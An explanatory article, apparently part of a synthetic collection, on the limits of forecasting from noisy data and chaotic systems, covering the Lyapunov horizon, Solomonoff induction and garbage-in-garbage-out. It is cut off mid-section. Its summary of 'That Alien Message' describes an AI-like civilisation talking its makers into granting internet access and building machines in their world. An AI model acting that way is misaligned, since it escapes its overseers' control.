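# Limits on prediction and intelligence from noisy data and chaotic dynamics

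## What noise, bias and chaos do to a forecast

A forecast can fail because the forecaster reasons badly, because the data are poor, or because the system magnifies small errors until they overwhelm the forecast. Physicists and statisticians have long asked to what extent better reasoning can make up for poor data and magnified errors. The question has come up again in discussions of superintelligence, meaning a reasoner far better than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks but still subject to physical law. If data and dynamics set the limit, even the most capable reasoner would forecast many things hardly better than people do, but if the limit is human reasoning, the room for improvement could be very large.

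The classic picture of unlimited prediction comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902). Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and could analyse all of it. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain". His evidence came from astronomy. Halley had recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same body and predicted its return for the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path and predicted its closest approach to the Sun near the beginning of April 1759, and astronomers saw it return. Laplace thought that a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's, and that the two look different only because of human ignorance.

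Laplace's intelligence has enormous computing power, which a superintelligence might partly match, but it also has exact data and exact laws, which no real agent has. Every instrument has finite precision. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) adds other sources of small error: theories applied outside the conditions in which they have been tested, numerical error, outside forces missing from the model, and thermal and quantum effects at small scales. These errors would not matter much if small errors in the data always led to small errors in the forecast. According to *Chaos at fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013), physicists tacitly assumed this until the nineteenth century, and their success with planets and comets gave them little reason to doubt it. Whether the assumption holds depends on the kind of error and the kind of system.

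### Noise and bias

Averaging independent measurements reduces noise, which is random error, but leaves bias, which is systematic error, unchanged. Suppose a kitchen scale's readings scatter with a standard deviation of 10 grams and are also 5 grams too heavy on average because its zero is set wrongly. A cook weighs the same bag of flour n times and averages the readings. The variances of independent errors add, so the sum of the readings has a variance of 100n and the average has a variance of 100/n. The typical error from noise is the square root of that, 10/√n grams, while the bias remains 5 grams.

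| Weighings averaged | Typical error from noise | Error from bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 g | 5 g |
| 100 | 1 g | 5 g |
| 10,000 | 0.1 g | 5 g |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 g | 5 g |

After a million weighings, the cook's average is very precise but still wrong. Even when the only error is random noise, each further decimal digit takes a hundred times as many measurements. Cleverer averaging does not help in simple cases, such as estimating a coin's chance of heads. For these, the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives 1/√n as the fastest rate at which any estimator's error can shrink as the number of measurements, n, grows.

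Detecting a small bias in a coin takes many tosses. Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery predicted from the mechanics of a wobbling coin that a tossed coin lands on the side that faced up at the start about 51 percent of the time. Su, in *Are Coins Fair?*, estimates that telling 51 percent from 50 with any confidence would take about 250,000 tosses. That figure is cautious, since the gap is already two standard errors at 10,000 tosses. In *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (2023), Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues reported 350,757 tosses by 48 people, some made in sessions of up to 12 hours. The coins landed on their starting side 50.8 percent of the time.

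The coin-toss data from Bartoš and colleagues also show that wrongly assuming independence makes an estimate look too precise. When they treated all 350,757 tosses as independent, their 95 percent interval for the chance of a same-side landing was 0.506 to 0.509. But individual tossers ranged from 0.487 to 0.601, and allowing for those differences made the interval about three times as wide, from 0.505 to 0.515. The precision of an estimate for people in general is limited by the number of tossers, which was only 48.

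Weighing more flour will never reveal the scale's 5-gram offset, because every reading includes the same error. Correcting the bias requires a different kind of data, such as readings of a certified one-kilogram weight on the same scale, repeated enough times to average out the noise.

### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Statisticians sort uncertainty by whether more information would remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), call the reducible part epistemic and the irreducible part aleatoric. Their model example of aleatoric uncertainty is a coin flip, which they say no additional source of information can settle "except Laplace's demon", a common name for Laplace's intelligence.

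A fast camera could measure enough to predict a coin toss, because a coin in flight obeys Newton's laws. Diaconis had engineers at Harvard build a mechanical flipper to test this, and Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004) reported that a coin launched in exactly the same way lands in exactly the same way. *Probability, physics, and the coin toss* (Mahadevan and Yong, 2011) sets out the mechanics, which the mathematician Joseph Keller worked out for a thin coin that spins end over end and lands without bouncing. If such a coin leaves the hand heads up, its vertical speed u and spin ω determine the outcome. It stays in the air for 2u/g seconds, where g is the acceleration of gravity, and turns through an angle of 2uω/g. It lands heads if that angle is within a quarter turn of a whole number of turns.

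*Can One Hear the Fate of a Coin* gives about 55 turns a second for an amateur's tosses of US quarters. In a half-second flight, the coin turns about 27 times. To predict its final position to within a quarter turn, a forecast needs the spin rate and the flight time to within about one percent. An ordinary camera at 60 frames a second takes roughly one picture per turn, which is too few. A camera at 1,000 frames a second takes about 18 per turn, and a tenth of a second of film covers more than five turns. If software reads the coin's angle to within a few degrees, this film is enough to measure the spin rate to well within one percent.

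Suppose three people bet on one toss. Someone who does not know which side faced up at the start should give heads a 50 percent chance. Someone who saw heads facing up should give it about 51 percent. Someone who has the film and a reliable idea of where the hand will catch the coin can be close to certain of the result. The coin is the same for all three, so the uncertainty that remains depends on each observer's data. Laplace made this point with three urns, one holding only black balls and two holding only white. The chance of drawing black from the third urn is one third for a person who knows only that, one half for a person who also knows that the first urn is white, and certain for a person who knows that the first two are white. For a given observer, irreducible uncertainty is what remains after the best possible use of the available data.

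It also depends on which kind of data the observer can get. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a small example in which one hidden coin flip decides the label of every type 1 case. The training data contain only type 0 cases, whose labels don't depend on the flip. However many of these a learner sees, its uncertainty about type 1 stays at one bit, but a single type 1 case removes it. Similarly, more data from the flour would not help, while a little from the certified weight would settle the question.

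Some uncertainty may remain even with better data and models. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty that is irreducible only relative to a chosen model, as with a die roll, from uncertainty that belongs to the underlying theory. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, the moment when a radioactive atom decays is uncertain in the second sense, so better measurement would not make it predictable.

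### Chaos and the prediction horizon

The camera can predict the coin toss because errors in a coin's flight grow slowly. An error in the measured spin produces an error in the final angle that grows in proportion to the time in the air, so halving the measurement error allows an equally accurate prediction for a flight twice as long. Kapitaniak (2012), in *Randomness of the tossed coin*, points out that smooth boundaries separate the starting conditions that give heads from those that give tails, so away from a boundary the outcome is predictable if the error is small enough. Each bounce complicates the boundaries, but prediction becomes impossible at every level of measurement accuracy only in the limit of infinitely many bounces.

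Chaos is deterministic motion in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Henri Poincaré found it in the late 1880s in the motion of three bodies under gravity, but it became an established subject only after the work of Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT. Around 1960, Lorenz was running a simplified weather model with 12 variables. To look at one stretch again, he typed in figures from an earlier printout, which had rounded the numbers to three decimal places, while the computer worked with more. In Lorenz's account, which Motter and Campbell reprint, the differences between the new and old results doubled about every four days until all resemblance disappeared somewhere in the second month of simulated weather.

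Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, demonstrated sensitivity to initial conditions with three equations and gave a general argument for it. A system whose variables stay within fixed bounds must eventually come back very close to a state it has been in before. If nearby states stayed close together, the system would then approximately repeat its history forever. So in a bounded system that never settles into repetition, nearby states must move apart. Prediction of the sufficiently distant future is then "impossible by any method, unless the present conditions are known exactly". Lorenz did not determine how distant that is for the atmosphere, and wrote that it could be a few days or a few centuries.

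The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, turns this into a number. It is the average exponential rate at which two nearby states separate, so that an initial error δ grows to about δe^(λt) after a time t. A positive λ in a bounded system means chaos. Setting the grown error equal to the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate, Δ, and solving for the time gives the horizon formula, which appears in the review by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, *Predictability*:

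T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Lorenz's rerun is a fair check. Rounding to three decimals introduces an error of up to 0.0005. If the model's variables were of order one, that error had to double 11 times to fill their range. At four days per doubling, that takes 44 days, which falls in the second month.

Lorenz noticed that each peak of one variable in his three equations almost exactly determined the next peak. He idealised this relation as a rule for numbers M between 0 and 1, which doubles M if it is below one half and replaces it with 2 − 2M if it is above. A small error in M doubles at every step. Substituting x = sin²(πM/2) turns the rule into x → 4x(1 − x), the logistic map, a standard textbook example of chaos. The substitution does not change the long-run growth rate λ, which is ln 2, or about 0.693 per step. In the logistic map, however, errors double only on average, because a single step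 multiplies a small error by |4 − 8x|, which is near 0 in the middle of the range and near 4 at its ends.

With λ = ln 2 and a tolerable error as wide as the whole range (Δ = 1), the formula gives the following.

| Error in the starting value | Steps before the forecast is worthless |
|---|---|
| one in a thousand | about 10 |
| one in a million | about 20 |
| one in a thousand million | about 30 |
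| one in a million million | about 40 |

Each extra decimal digit adds 3.3 steps to the horizon, however many digits the forecaster already has. Tightening the tolerance to a tenth of the range shortens every entry by only 3.3 steps. Heninger and Johnson describe this pattern as logarithmic returns to precision. The horizon therefore depends mostly on λ, which is a property of the system, and only weakly on the quality of the measurement.

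Noise and bias enter the formula through δ. If a forecaster averages n independent readings of the starting state, each with noise σ, then δ is about σ/√n and the horizon becomes (1/λ)[ln(Δ/σ) + ½ ln n]. In the logistic map, doubling the number of readings adds half a step to the horizon. Moving the horizon from 20 steps to 40 by averaging alone would take about a trillion times as many readings. Averaging does not remove a bias b, so δ cannot fall below b and the gain eventually stops. An instrument that reads one thousandth too high limits forecasts of the logistic map to about 10 steps while the bias goes undetected.

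More computing power can delay the effects of rounding error. A program that carries sixteen digits can no longer predict the logistic map after some 53 steps, even from a perfect start, and a program that carries more digits can predict it for longer. Errors in the forecaster's laws are harder to fix. Boffetta and colleagues count inexact knowledge of the laws as a separate source of unpredictability, and in a chaotic system it has much the same effect as a bad measurement. If the true coefficient in the map is 3.999999 and the forecaster uses 4, each step adds a new error of up to a quarter of a millionth, and repeated doubling of these errors makes the forecast worthless after twenty-odd steps.

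The formula describes only errors that are still small, and it uses an average growth rate, so a forecast can last longer or shorter than T depending on its starting state. Much of the review by Boffetta and colleagues covers systems such as turbulent fluids, in which large errors grow at a different rate from tiny ones and a single λ can be misleading.

### What survives the horizon

The prediction horizon is the time after which a forecast from given data is no better than a guess from long-run statistics. Those statistics can still be informative. For nearly every starting value, Lorenz's idealised rule spreads its numbers evenly between 0 and 1 over a long run. Converted to the logistic map, this means x lies in the lowest tenth of its range on about 20 percent of steps, in the highest tenth on another 20 percent, and in the middle tenth on only 6 percent. A forecaster who has lost track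 of x by step 20 can still give the correct odds for step 1,000.

The coin toss shows where such stable odds come from. On a chart of spin against vertical speed, Keller's heads and tails regions form alternating bands, which get narrower as the toss gets more vigorous. No one can repeat a toss exactly by hand, so a person's tosses cover a patch of the chart. For vigorous tosses, the patch contains many thin bands, and half its area is heads and half is tails wherever it lies. The odds therefore stay even despite large changes in how people toss, although tiny differences in spin or speed can change the result of any one toss.

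Computers can estimate the statistics of a chaotic system even though the path they compute diverges from the true one. Motter and Campbell explain this by shadowing, in which the computed path stays close, for a given stretch of time, to an exact path that started from a slightly different point. Lorenz's rerun from rounded numbers was therefore as representative of his model's behaviour as the original run.

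Heninger and Johnson name two cases in which statistical prediction can fail too. In non-stationary chaos, the long-run distribution itself drifts unpredictably. In multistable chaos, a system can settle into quite different patterns of behaviour depending on how it starts. Some regularities may remain even in these cases, and Heninger and Johnson allow that a superintelligence could find patterns that people have missed, though it could not recover the detail that chaos has made unpredictable.

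### Three views of the limit

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about what it implies for a very powerful reasoner. Some think humans come nowhere near the limits of their data, so a better reasoner could extract far more from the same observations. Others hold that wrong inputs give wrong outputs ("garbage in, garbage out") and that reasoning cannot correct false data or recover missing data. Heninger and Johnson represent the view that chaos sets a low limit on forecasting in some domains people care about, including human behaviour, and that extra intelligence soon adds little there.

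## The case that reasoning can extract far more from data than people do

*That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the best-known statement of the view that people learn far less from data than the data allows. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, describes a civilisation that works out the physics of an unfamiliar universe from a handful of coded pictures.

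### The alien message

The story takes place in a world where the average person would score 140 on today's IQ tests. One night, stars begin to change brightness, one each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. Some brighten and others dim, so astronomers can record the changes as ones and zeros.

The second block of 32 bits in the message differs from the first in only 7 places, and after 16,384 bits the message begins to roughly repeat itself. Since 16,384 is 512 times 32, analysts arrange the blocks in rows of 512. Each block then resembles the ones above and beside it, which suggests a picture, but the blocks change less along a row than down a column, which would not happen in an ordinary picture on a symmetrical grid. The stars stop flickering after 256 rows. The full grid contains 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte, and took a month and a half to arrive.

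After years of work, researchers are left with two explanations. The grid could be a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another, or it could encode a cellular automaton, an array of cells that change according to fixed local rules. To guard against theories that merely fit data their inventors have already seen, researchers show gifted students only the first 32 rows and test the students' models on the other 224.

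More grids follow at ten-year intervals. The first 128 bits of the Second Grid fit small movements of the five-dimensional objects and look nothing like what the leading automaton theories predict. Physicists then propose laws of motion. The Third Grid shows for the first time how the movements change, and physicists use this information about acceleration to make major revisions to the laws. The Fourth adds little, and the Fifth, Sixth and Seventh look almost exactly as expected.

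The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the senders, who think far more slowly, stand for its makers. The humans eventually conclude that they live in a simulation, talk the senders into giving them internet access, and build machines in the senders' world. This takes half a billion years of human time, which is three days for the senders.

Yudkowsky concludes that, in our own universe, a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps ranking it below Newton's mechanics. It might even think of the theory from one frame that showed a blade of grass bending under its own weight. Three frames are enough to show an acceleration, and Riemann had invented the necessary geometry before Einstein used it, so Yudkowsky thinks inventing the theory takes little observation. He claims only that a good enough reasoner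 would think of the theory, not that three frames would establish it. The blogger titotal disputed even this weaker claim in a 2023 reply.

The story is an illustration, not evidence, because Yudkowsky invented its physics and could make it as easy to infer as he liked. The message also arrives without transmission errors, and its readers already have mathematics and science that they developed in a rich world of their own.

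### Bounded does not mean low

Yudkowsky concedes three limits on inference. One is that a single bit can remove, on average, at most half of the remaining probability. Suppose that hypotheses with a combined probability of p predict a one and the rest predict a zero. A one arrives with probability p and removes 1 − p, while a zero arrives with probability 1 − p and removes p. The average amount removed is therefore 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. At best, 20 bits can pick out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones.

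He also concedes that a redundant message conveys no more information than its compressed version. In the story, someone who has the first block and knows that seven bits have changed can narrow the second block to 3,365,856 possibilities, so the 32-bit block conveys only about 22 bits of information.

A bit carries no information about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across all the worlds the reasoner thinks possible, but a correlation of exactly zero is rare. For example, weighing flour cannot by itself reveal that a kitchen scale reads 5 grams too high. If the bag is labeled "1,000 g", however, an average reading of 1,005 grams is some evidence of that error, though the mill may have overfilled the bag. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to exploit a great many weak connections like this.

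He puts the bound on inference, which he takes to be Solomonoff induction, far above anything the civilisation in his story achieves. He would even bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to it. His main point is that people who hear that inference has a bound wrongly assume it lies near the level they are used to. He compares this to a supernova, whose power is also bounded, though a flame-retardant suit would not protect anyone from it.

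### Solomonoff induction

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, published a method for predicting the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far. Its hypotheses are all the programs that a universal computer could run. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) present the method as a union of Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations and William of Occam's advice to prefer the simplest.

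The method gives each program a starting weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits. This is also the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. It then discards every program whose output contradicts the data. The probability that the next bit is a one is the share of the remaining weight on programs that output a one next. If M(x) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with the data x, this probability is M(x1)/M(x).

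In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) compares a program that prints zeros forever with a longer one that prints ten zeros and then ones. If they take 20 and 35 bits, the shorter program starts with 32,768 times the weight of the longer one, because each extra bit halves a program's weight. Both programs print ten zeros first, so seeing those zeros leaves the ratio unchanged. If these were the only two programs, the chance of another zero would then be 32,768 in 32,769. A one in eleventh place would be enough to eliminate the shorter program.

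The same applies to the falling apple. If a program based on Newton's law and a longer program based on general relativity produce identical webcam frames, the frames cannot change the ratio of the programs' weights. General relativity could therefore be among the hypotheses under consideration after three frames, as Yudkowsky says, and still be less probable than Newton's law after three thousand.

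For noisy data, the hypotheses are probability distributions, and each starts with a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Bayes' rule then raises the weight of the distributions that gave a higher probability to what happened. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that this version and the version with deterministic programs agree up to a constant factor.

Solomonoff proved that his predictor learns quickly if a short program describes the truth. The expected squared difference between the predicted probability and the true one, summed over the whole future, is at most K ln 2 plus a constant, where K is the length of the shortest true program. The bound holds because the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^(−K), so the mixture of all hypotheses gives any data at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the truth gives them. If each prediction is scored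 by minus the logarithm (in base 2) of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, the mixture's total score is never more than K bits worse than the truth's, however long the sequence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives the general result that a mixture's total score is worse than any member's by at most minus the logarithm of that member's starting weight.

Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates an infinite sequence with no randomness. The probabilities that the predictor gives to wrong bits then add up to at most 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693, over the whole sequence. Each wrong guess adds at least 1/2 to that sum, so the predictor can make at most 1,386 wrong guesses. This matches the limit of about 1.4 errors per bit of program in Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A direct count lowers the limit to 1,000 wrong guesses, even in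 a trillion bits, because each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight and the true program, which starts with weight 2^(−1,000), is never eliminated.

If a 100,000-bit program had generated the First Grid in Yudkowsky's story, Solomonoff induction would have guessed at most 100,000 of its 4,194,304 bits wrong, or 2.4 percent. This bound on total errors does not fix when they occur, but Rathmanner and Hutter also give a bound on future errors. In their example, a picture whose shortest description is about a million bits repeats forever. The total bound allows hundreds of thousands of errors before the first showing, but after it a very short program can predict the rest by copying the picture, so very few errors remain.

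### How much of the ideal survives in practice

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every sequence. Solomonoff still thought it could serve as a "gold standard" to approximate. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect chess, which would require searching every line of play to the end. No machine can do that, yet Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with a much smaller search. Practical approximations limit how long programs can run or consider only a restricted class of programs.

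However, no approximation can keep the full guarantee. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. A program can generate such a sequence by running the predictor at each step and outputting the bit to which it gives the lower probability. The predictor will never do better than guessing on this sequence. Any superintelligence that runs on a physical computer presumably has such blind spots. They may matter little for predicting falling apples, which don't adapt to anyone's predictions, but an opponent able to simulate the superintelligence could exploit them.

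Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much error smaller imperfections can cause. If a predictor's total score is within η bits of the ideal on average over all environments, its extra error is also of order η on average. But in a particular environment with a shortest program of K bits, the extra error can be of order η × 2^K, which is about a million when η is a thousandth of a bit and K is 30 bits. In their construction, the predictor matches the ideal except after one rare opening sequence, when it guesses blindly for a long time. The opening is so rare that the average hardly changes, but an environment that always begins that way triggers the flaw every time. This is a worst case and need not describe any real system, but it shows that a predictor very close to the ideal on average can still do badly in an unusual environment.

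A separate difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the computer's language. Neth points out that in a "gruesome" language, "ten zeros, then ones" could be shorter than "zeros forever". The usual reply is that any computer can run another's programs with a translator added in front. If the translator takes 5,000 bits, switching computers adds at most 5,000 possible errors. That matters little to someone with billions of observations but can be decisive for someone with few. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any continuation of any short sequence, some choice of computer predicts that continuation. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a 2015 result by Leike and Hutter that any rule for choosing actions can count as optimal on a suitable computer.

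*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one minimal computer, which would keep the hidden constants small. But this agreement would not show that nature's laws are short in that computer's language. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest putting all existing scientific knowledge before the new data, so that the sequence is no longer short. A superintelligence trained on human writing would start in roughly this position. But it would then know general relativity from textbooks, so the apple example would no longer test how much a reasoner can extract from three frames.

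Neth argues that the two standard defences also conflict. Idealised predictors built on different computers almost surely converge as data accumulate, but computable approximations of them might not. Two approximations can rule out different sequences from the start, and can then move towards complete disagreement as they receive more of the same evidence.

Even the ideal predictor converges only to the right probabilities. Suppose a coin lands on its starting side 51 percent of the time, independently on each toss. Solomonoff induction would soon settle near 0.51, but it would still lose 49 percent of its bets. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* compares Solomonoff's predictor with an "informed" one that knows the true distribution from the beginning. The informed predictor would also lose 49 percent of its bets on this coin, and neither could do better using only the record of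 past tosses.

In a chaotic system, the same ceiling can be low even without randomness. A very short program can encode the rule of the logistic map, but it also needs the starting value, and each binary digit of that value adds a bit to the program's length. If a forecaster sees only whether each value is in the lower or upper half of the range, the resulting sequence has the statistics of fair coin tosses for nearly every starting value. Each step reveals about one new bit of the starting value, so Solomonoff induction would guess the next half correctly only 50 percent of the time. The learning bound is therefore much more encouraging for discovering laws, which may be short, than for forecasts that depend on a long and mostly unmeasured starting state.

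### Predicting text by modelling its causes

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky made a related argument about large language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. He argued that predicting a writer can take more intelligence than being that writer. He was replying to the view, held by some people, that the models would level off at human ability because humans wrote the text.

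One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The writer only had to multiply, but someone predicting the line from left to right has to factor the product. Similarly, scientists write a paper's results section after running the experiment, while a predictor has to anticipate the outcome. A person can make a mistake without trying, but predicting which mistake takes detailed knowledge of that person. Writers can also spend days on a passage that a language model must predict in a fixed number of steps per token. Yudkowsky quotes the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's remark that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes "of which the text is a shadow".

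Li and Teng describe an earlier result that a sufficiently flexible model, trained perfectly to minimise log loss over many kinds of sequence, behaves like a Bayesian mixture of the processes that generated them. If the training sequences came from all computable processes, weighted by simplicity, the model would perform Solomonoff induction. Real models fall short of this because they have limited capacity and learn from finite data.

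Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected to his claim that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". One commenter pointed out that being human has no fixed level of difficulty, since people can always improve. Yudkowsky affirmed a narrower claim, that matching human ability is not enough to solve the prediction task, so training still rewards improvement beyond that point. This claim is sound, but a particular model may never reach the level of ability that training rewards. One commenter also considered it academic to ask about a model trained only on human text, since training later came to include synthetic data and other methods.

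Another of Yudkowsky's examples shows that sufficient data can still be useless in practice. A cryptographic hash function turns an input into a scrambled code that is easy to compute and extremely hard to reverse. A long enough code may contain all the information needed to identify a random 128-bit input, and Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which has unlimited time, could find it by trying every possibility. A computer that tested 10^18 inputs a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Unless it found a flaw in the function, a superintelligence subject to physical law could not find the input. So no real reasoner could close the whole gap between human performance and the theoretical ceiling.

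### Errors that people cannot foresee

A superintelligence would therefore make mistakes. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept this in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they argue that people could not predict what the mistakes would be. They imagine aliens with thousands of years more science than humans estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. The estimate would not be exact, but it would be foolish to expect it to be 10 percent too low because the aliens forgot how light hydrogen is. The aliens would already have made any correction a person could think of.

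Yudkowsky and Soares call this relative efficiency. Alice is epistemically efficient relative to Bob, within some domain, if Bob cannot predict how her probabilities are mistaken, even though they may not be the best possible. She is instrumentally efficient relative to him if he cannot predict how her choices fall short of her goals. Their everyday example is a heavily traded share, whose price often turns out to be wrong. Few people can tell beforehand whether it is too high or too low, because anyone who could would trade on that knowledge and move the price. In chess, Magnus Carlsen is efficient relative to most human players, although the chess program Stockfish can find flaws in his moves. A slightly stronger player is not efficient relative to a weaker one, because the stronger player still makes blunders that the weaker one can see.

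Relative efficiency does not depend on how much a superintelligence could predict. Beyond the prediction horizon of a chaotic system, a competent human and a superintelligence would both forecast the long-run average, and neither could predict the other's errors.

The argument also works best when both sides have the same information. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some of their friends made money by anticipating how COVID lockdowns would affect share prices before the market reacted. Different data can give a less capable reasoner the same kind of advantage. A cook who had checked the faulty kitchen scale would know that a superintelligence would overestimate the flour by about 5 grams if it had only the scale's readings and no reason to suspect an offset.

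## The garbage-in-garbage-out case

People who think that data quality limits prediction often sum up their view as "garbage in, garbage out". If they are right, a superintelligence with bad data would reach the same wrong answers as everyone else, but faster.

### From Babbage to GIGO

The idea is older than electronic computers. In *Difference Engine No. I*, a chapter of his 1864 memoirs, the English inventor Charles Babbage recalled that a member of each House of Parliament had asked him about his calculating machine, "if you put into the machine wrong figures, will the right answers come out?" Babbage could not see what confusion of ideas would lead anyone to ask this. He did come close to an answer when he wrote that he could build his later Analytical Engine so that, if someone stopped it, turned its number wheels to any other digits and restarted it, it would still do the next calculation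 correctly. But he thought this useless, because the engine ought to be in a locked glass case anyway.

Babbage's method of making tables also shows what kind of error a calculation can catch. To list the price of meat at 5 pence a pound, the Difference Engine adds 5 for each extra pound, so a single slip makes every later entry wrong. A clerk can check the last entry by multiplication, and if it matches, the entries before it are almost certainly right too. This check would not catch a wrong price. If the butcher charges 6 pence and the clerk enters 5, addition and multiplication give the same wrong total.

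Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) reprints the earliest use of the slogan it found, a November 1957 article about the Army's computer programmers in an Indiana newspaper, *The Hammond Times*. One of the programmers, William Mellin, explained that a sloppily programmed problem gets an incorrect answer, and that the machine can't correct the programmer's mistakes because "It can't think for itself." Mellin was talking about bad programs, but by October 1961 a Virginia newspaper was using the phrase for the quality of the information people put into a computer.

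Nobody knows who coined the phrase. According to Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?*, IBM instructor George Fuechsel believed he had come up with it in 1958 or 1959, after the Army article. Shapiro (2006), in *Antedatings in the Yale Book of Quotations*, found a business journal quoting an unnamed consultant using it in 1959.

A letter in the *Los Angeles Times* in December 1961, which Word Histories also reprints, complained that data processing people used the slogan to defend themselves, when a proper system should include controls on its input. Programmers later added a second reading, "garbage in, gospel out". The *GIGO* entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, explains it as a comment on people's excessive trust in computerised data.

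Mellin's reason would not apply to a superintelligence, which could think for itself. It would notice, for example, that a kitchen scale that reads 900 kilograms for a bag of flour must be faulty. An argument against superintelligence needs a reason that applies to every reasoner, and information theory provides one.

### The data-processing inequality

Let X be something a person wants to know, Y the data, and Z anything computed from Y alone. The mutual information between X and Y, written I(X;Y), is the average number of bits by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X:

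I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty before seeing the data and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty afterwards. The data-processing inequality is

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

No computation on the data Y can produce more information about X than Y already contained. Anyone who has Y can compute the result Z, so having both is no more informative about X than having Y alone, and having only Z can't be more informative than having both. Adding random choices to the computation doesn't help, because they are unrelated to X.

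Suppose a witness reports the result of a fair coin toss and is wrong one time in ten. The toss has one bit of uncertainty, and the report removes about 0.53 bits of it, leaving about 0.47. A listener who has only the report can be right at most 90 percent of the time, however cleverly they analyse it.

This differs slightly from the maxim, because wrong data can be informative. A witness who always lies in answer to yes-or-no questions conveys the full bit to a listener who knows about the lying, because the listener can reverse every answer. A witness who guesses is right half the time but conveys nothing.

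The inequality also applies only to what someone computes from Y alone. If a second witness saw the toss and makes independent mistakes at the same rate, the two reports together carry about 0.74 bits. Prior knowledge can help in a similar way. Atlas Obscura credits autocorrect with reducing the garbage that reaches computers. A program that changes "Lodnon" to "London" gets the missing information from its list of place names.

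Finally, information can be present in the data but very hard to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example similar to the cryptographic hash, in which encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent look like noise to anyone who cannot decrypt them. The paper therefore defines usable information as how much the data improve the predictions of the best model in a chosen class. If the class contains every possible model, this equals mutual information. For a more limited class, it can be close to zero before decryption and large afterwards, so computation can create usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because processing only makes existing information easier to use.

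A limited reasoner can extract much more from one problem than from another very similar one. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on three cellular automata, each a row of 64 cells updated by its own rule. The models saw a starting row and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, they quickly learned to predict almost perfectly. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving as they used more computation. The starting row determines the outcome in all three cases, so anyone who applied the rule 48 times would predict every cell correctly.

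A superintelligence could therefore do better than people without violating the data-processing inequality, by knowing more, collecting data they have not collected and extracting information they cannot. The inequality limits it only where the relevant information is absent from all its data and knowledge.

### Identifiability

Some kinds of data can't settle a given question, no matter how much there is. Identifiability means that enough data of the available kind could distinguish between the competing explanations.

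Suppose a witness reports a series of coin tosses. The listener knows that the witness either always tells the truth or always lies, and considers the two equally likely. If the coin is fair, an honest witness and a liar produce the same kind of record, a random mix of heads and tails. Even a million reports would not reveal whether the witness is lying, so the listener learns nothing about the result of any particular toss.

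A little extra knowledge can change this, because real tosses slightly favour the side that starts facing up. If the listener sees that side before each toss, an honest witness will report that the coin landed on it about 51 percent of the time, and a liar about 49 percent. After 10,000 reports, that gap is about four standard errors, which is enough to expose a liar.

In an online debate about how much a superintelligence could infer from a picture, an engineer gave the more practical example of a megabyte of raw readings from a machine's sensors, with no description of the format. The file compresses well, so it clearly has structure. But it may not show whether a number is a distance or a temperature, or which calibration table converts it to physical units.

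### titotal's falling apples

titotal, a computational physicist, applied this kind of reasoning in 2023 to Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple in "That Alien Message". titotal took the claim to be that three frames would make Newton's law of gravity highly probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly probable. This is stronger than Yudkowsky's claim that a reasoner would think of the theory. titotal replied in advance that a monkey at a typewriter could write down Newton's equations, and that what matters is whether the frames provide knowledge someone could use.

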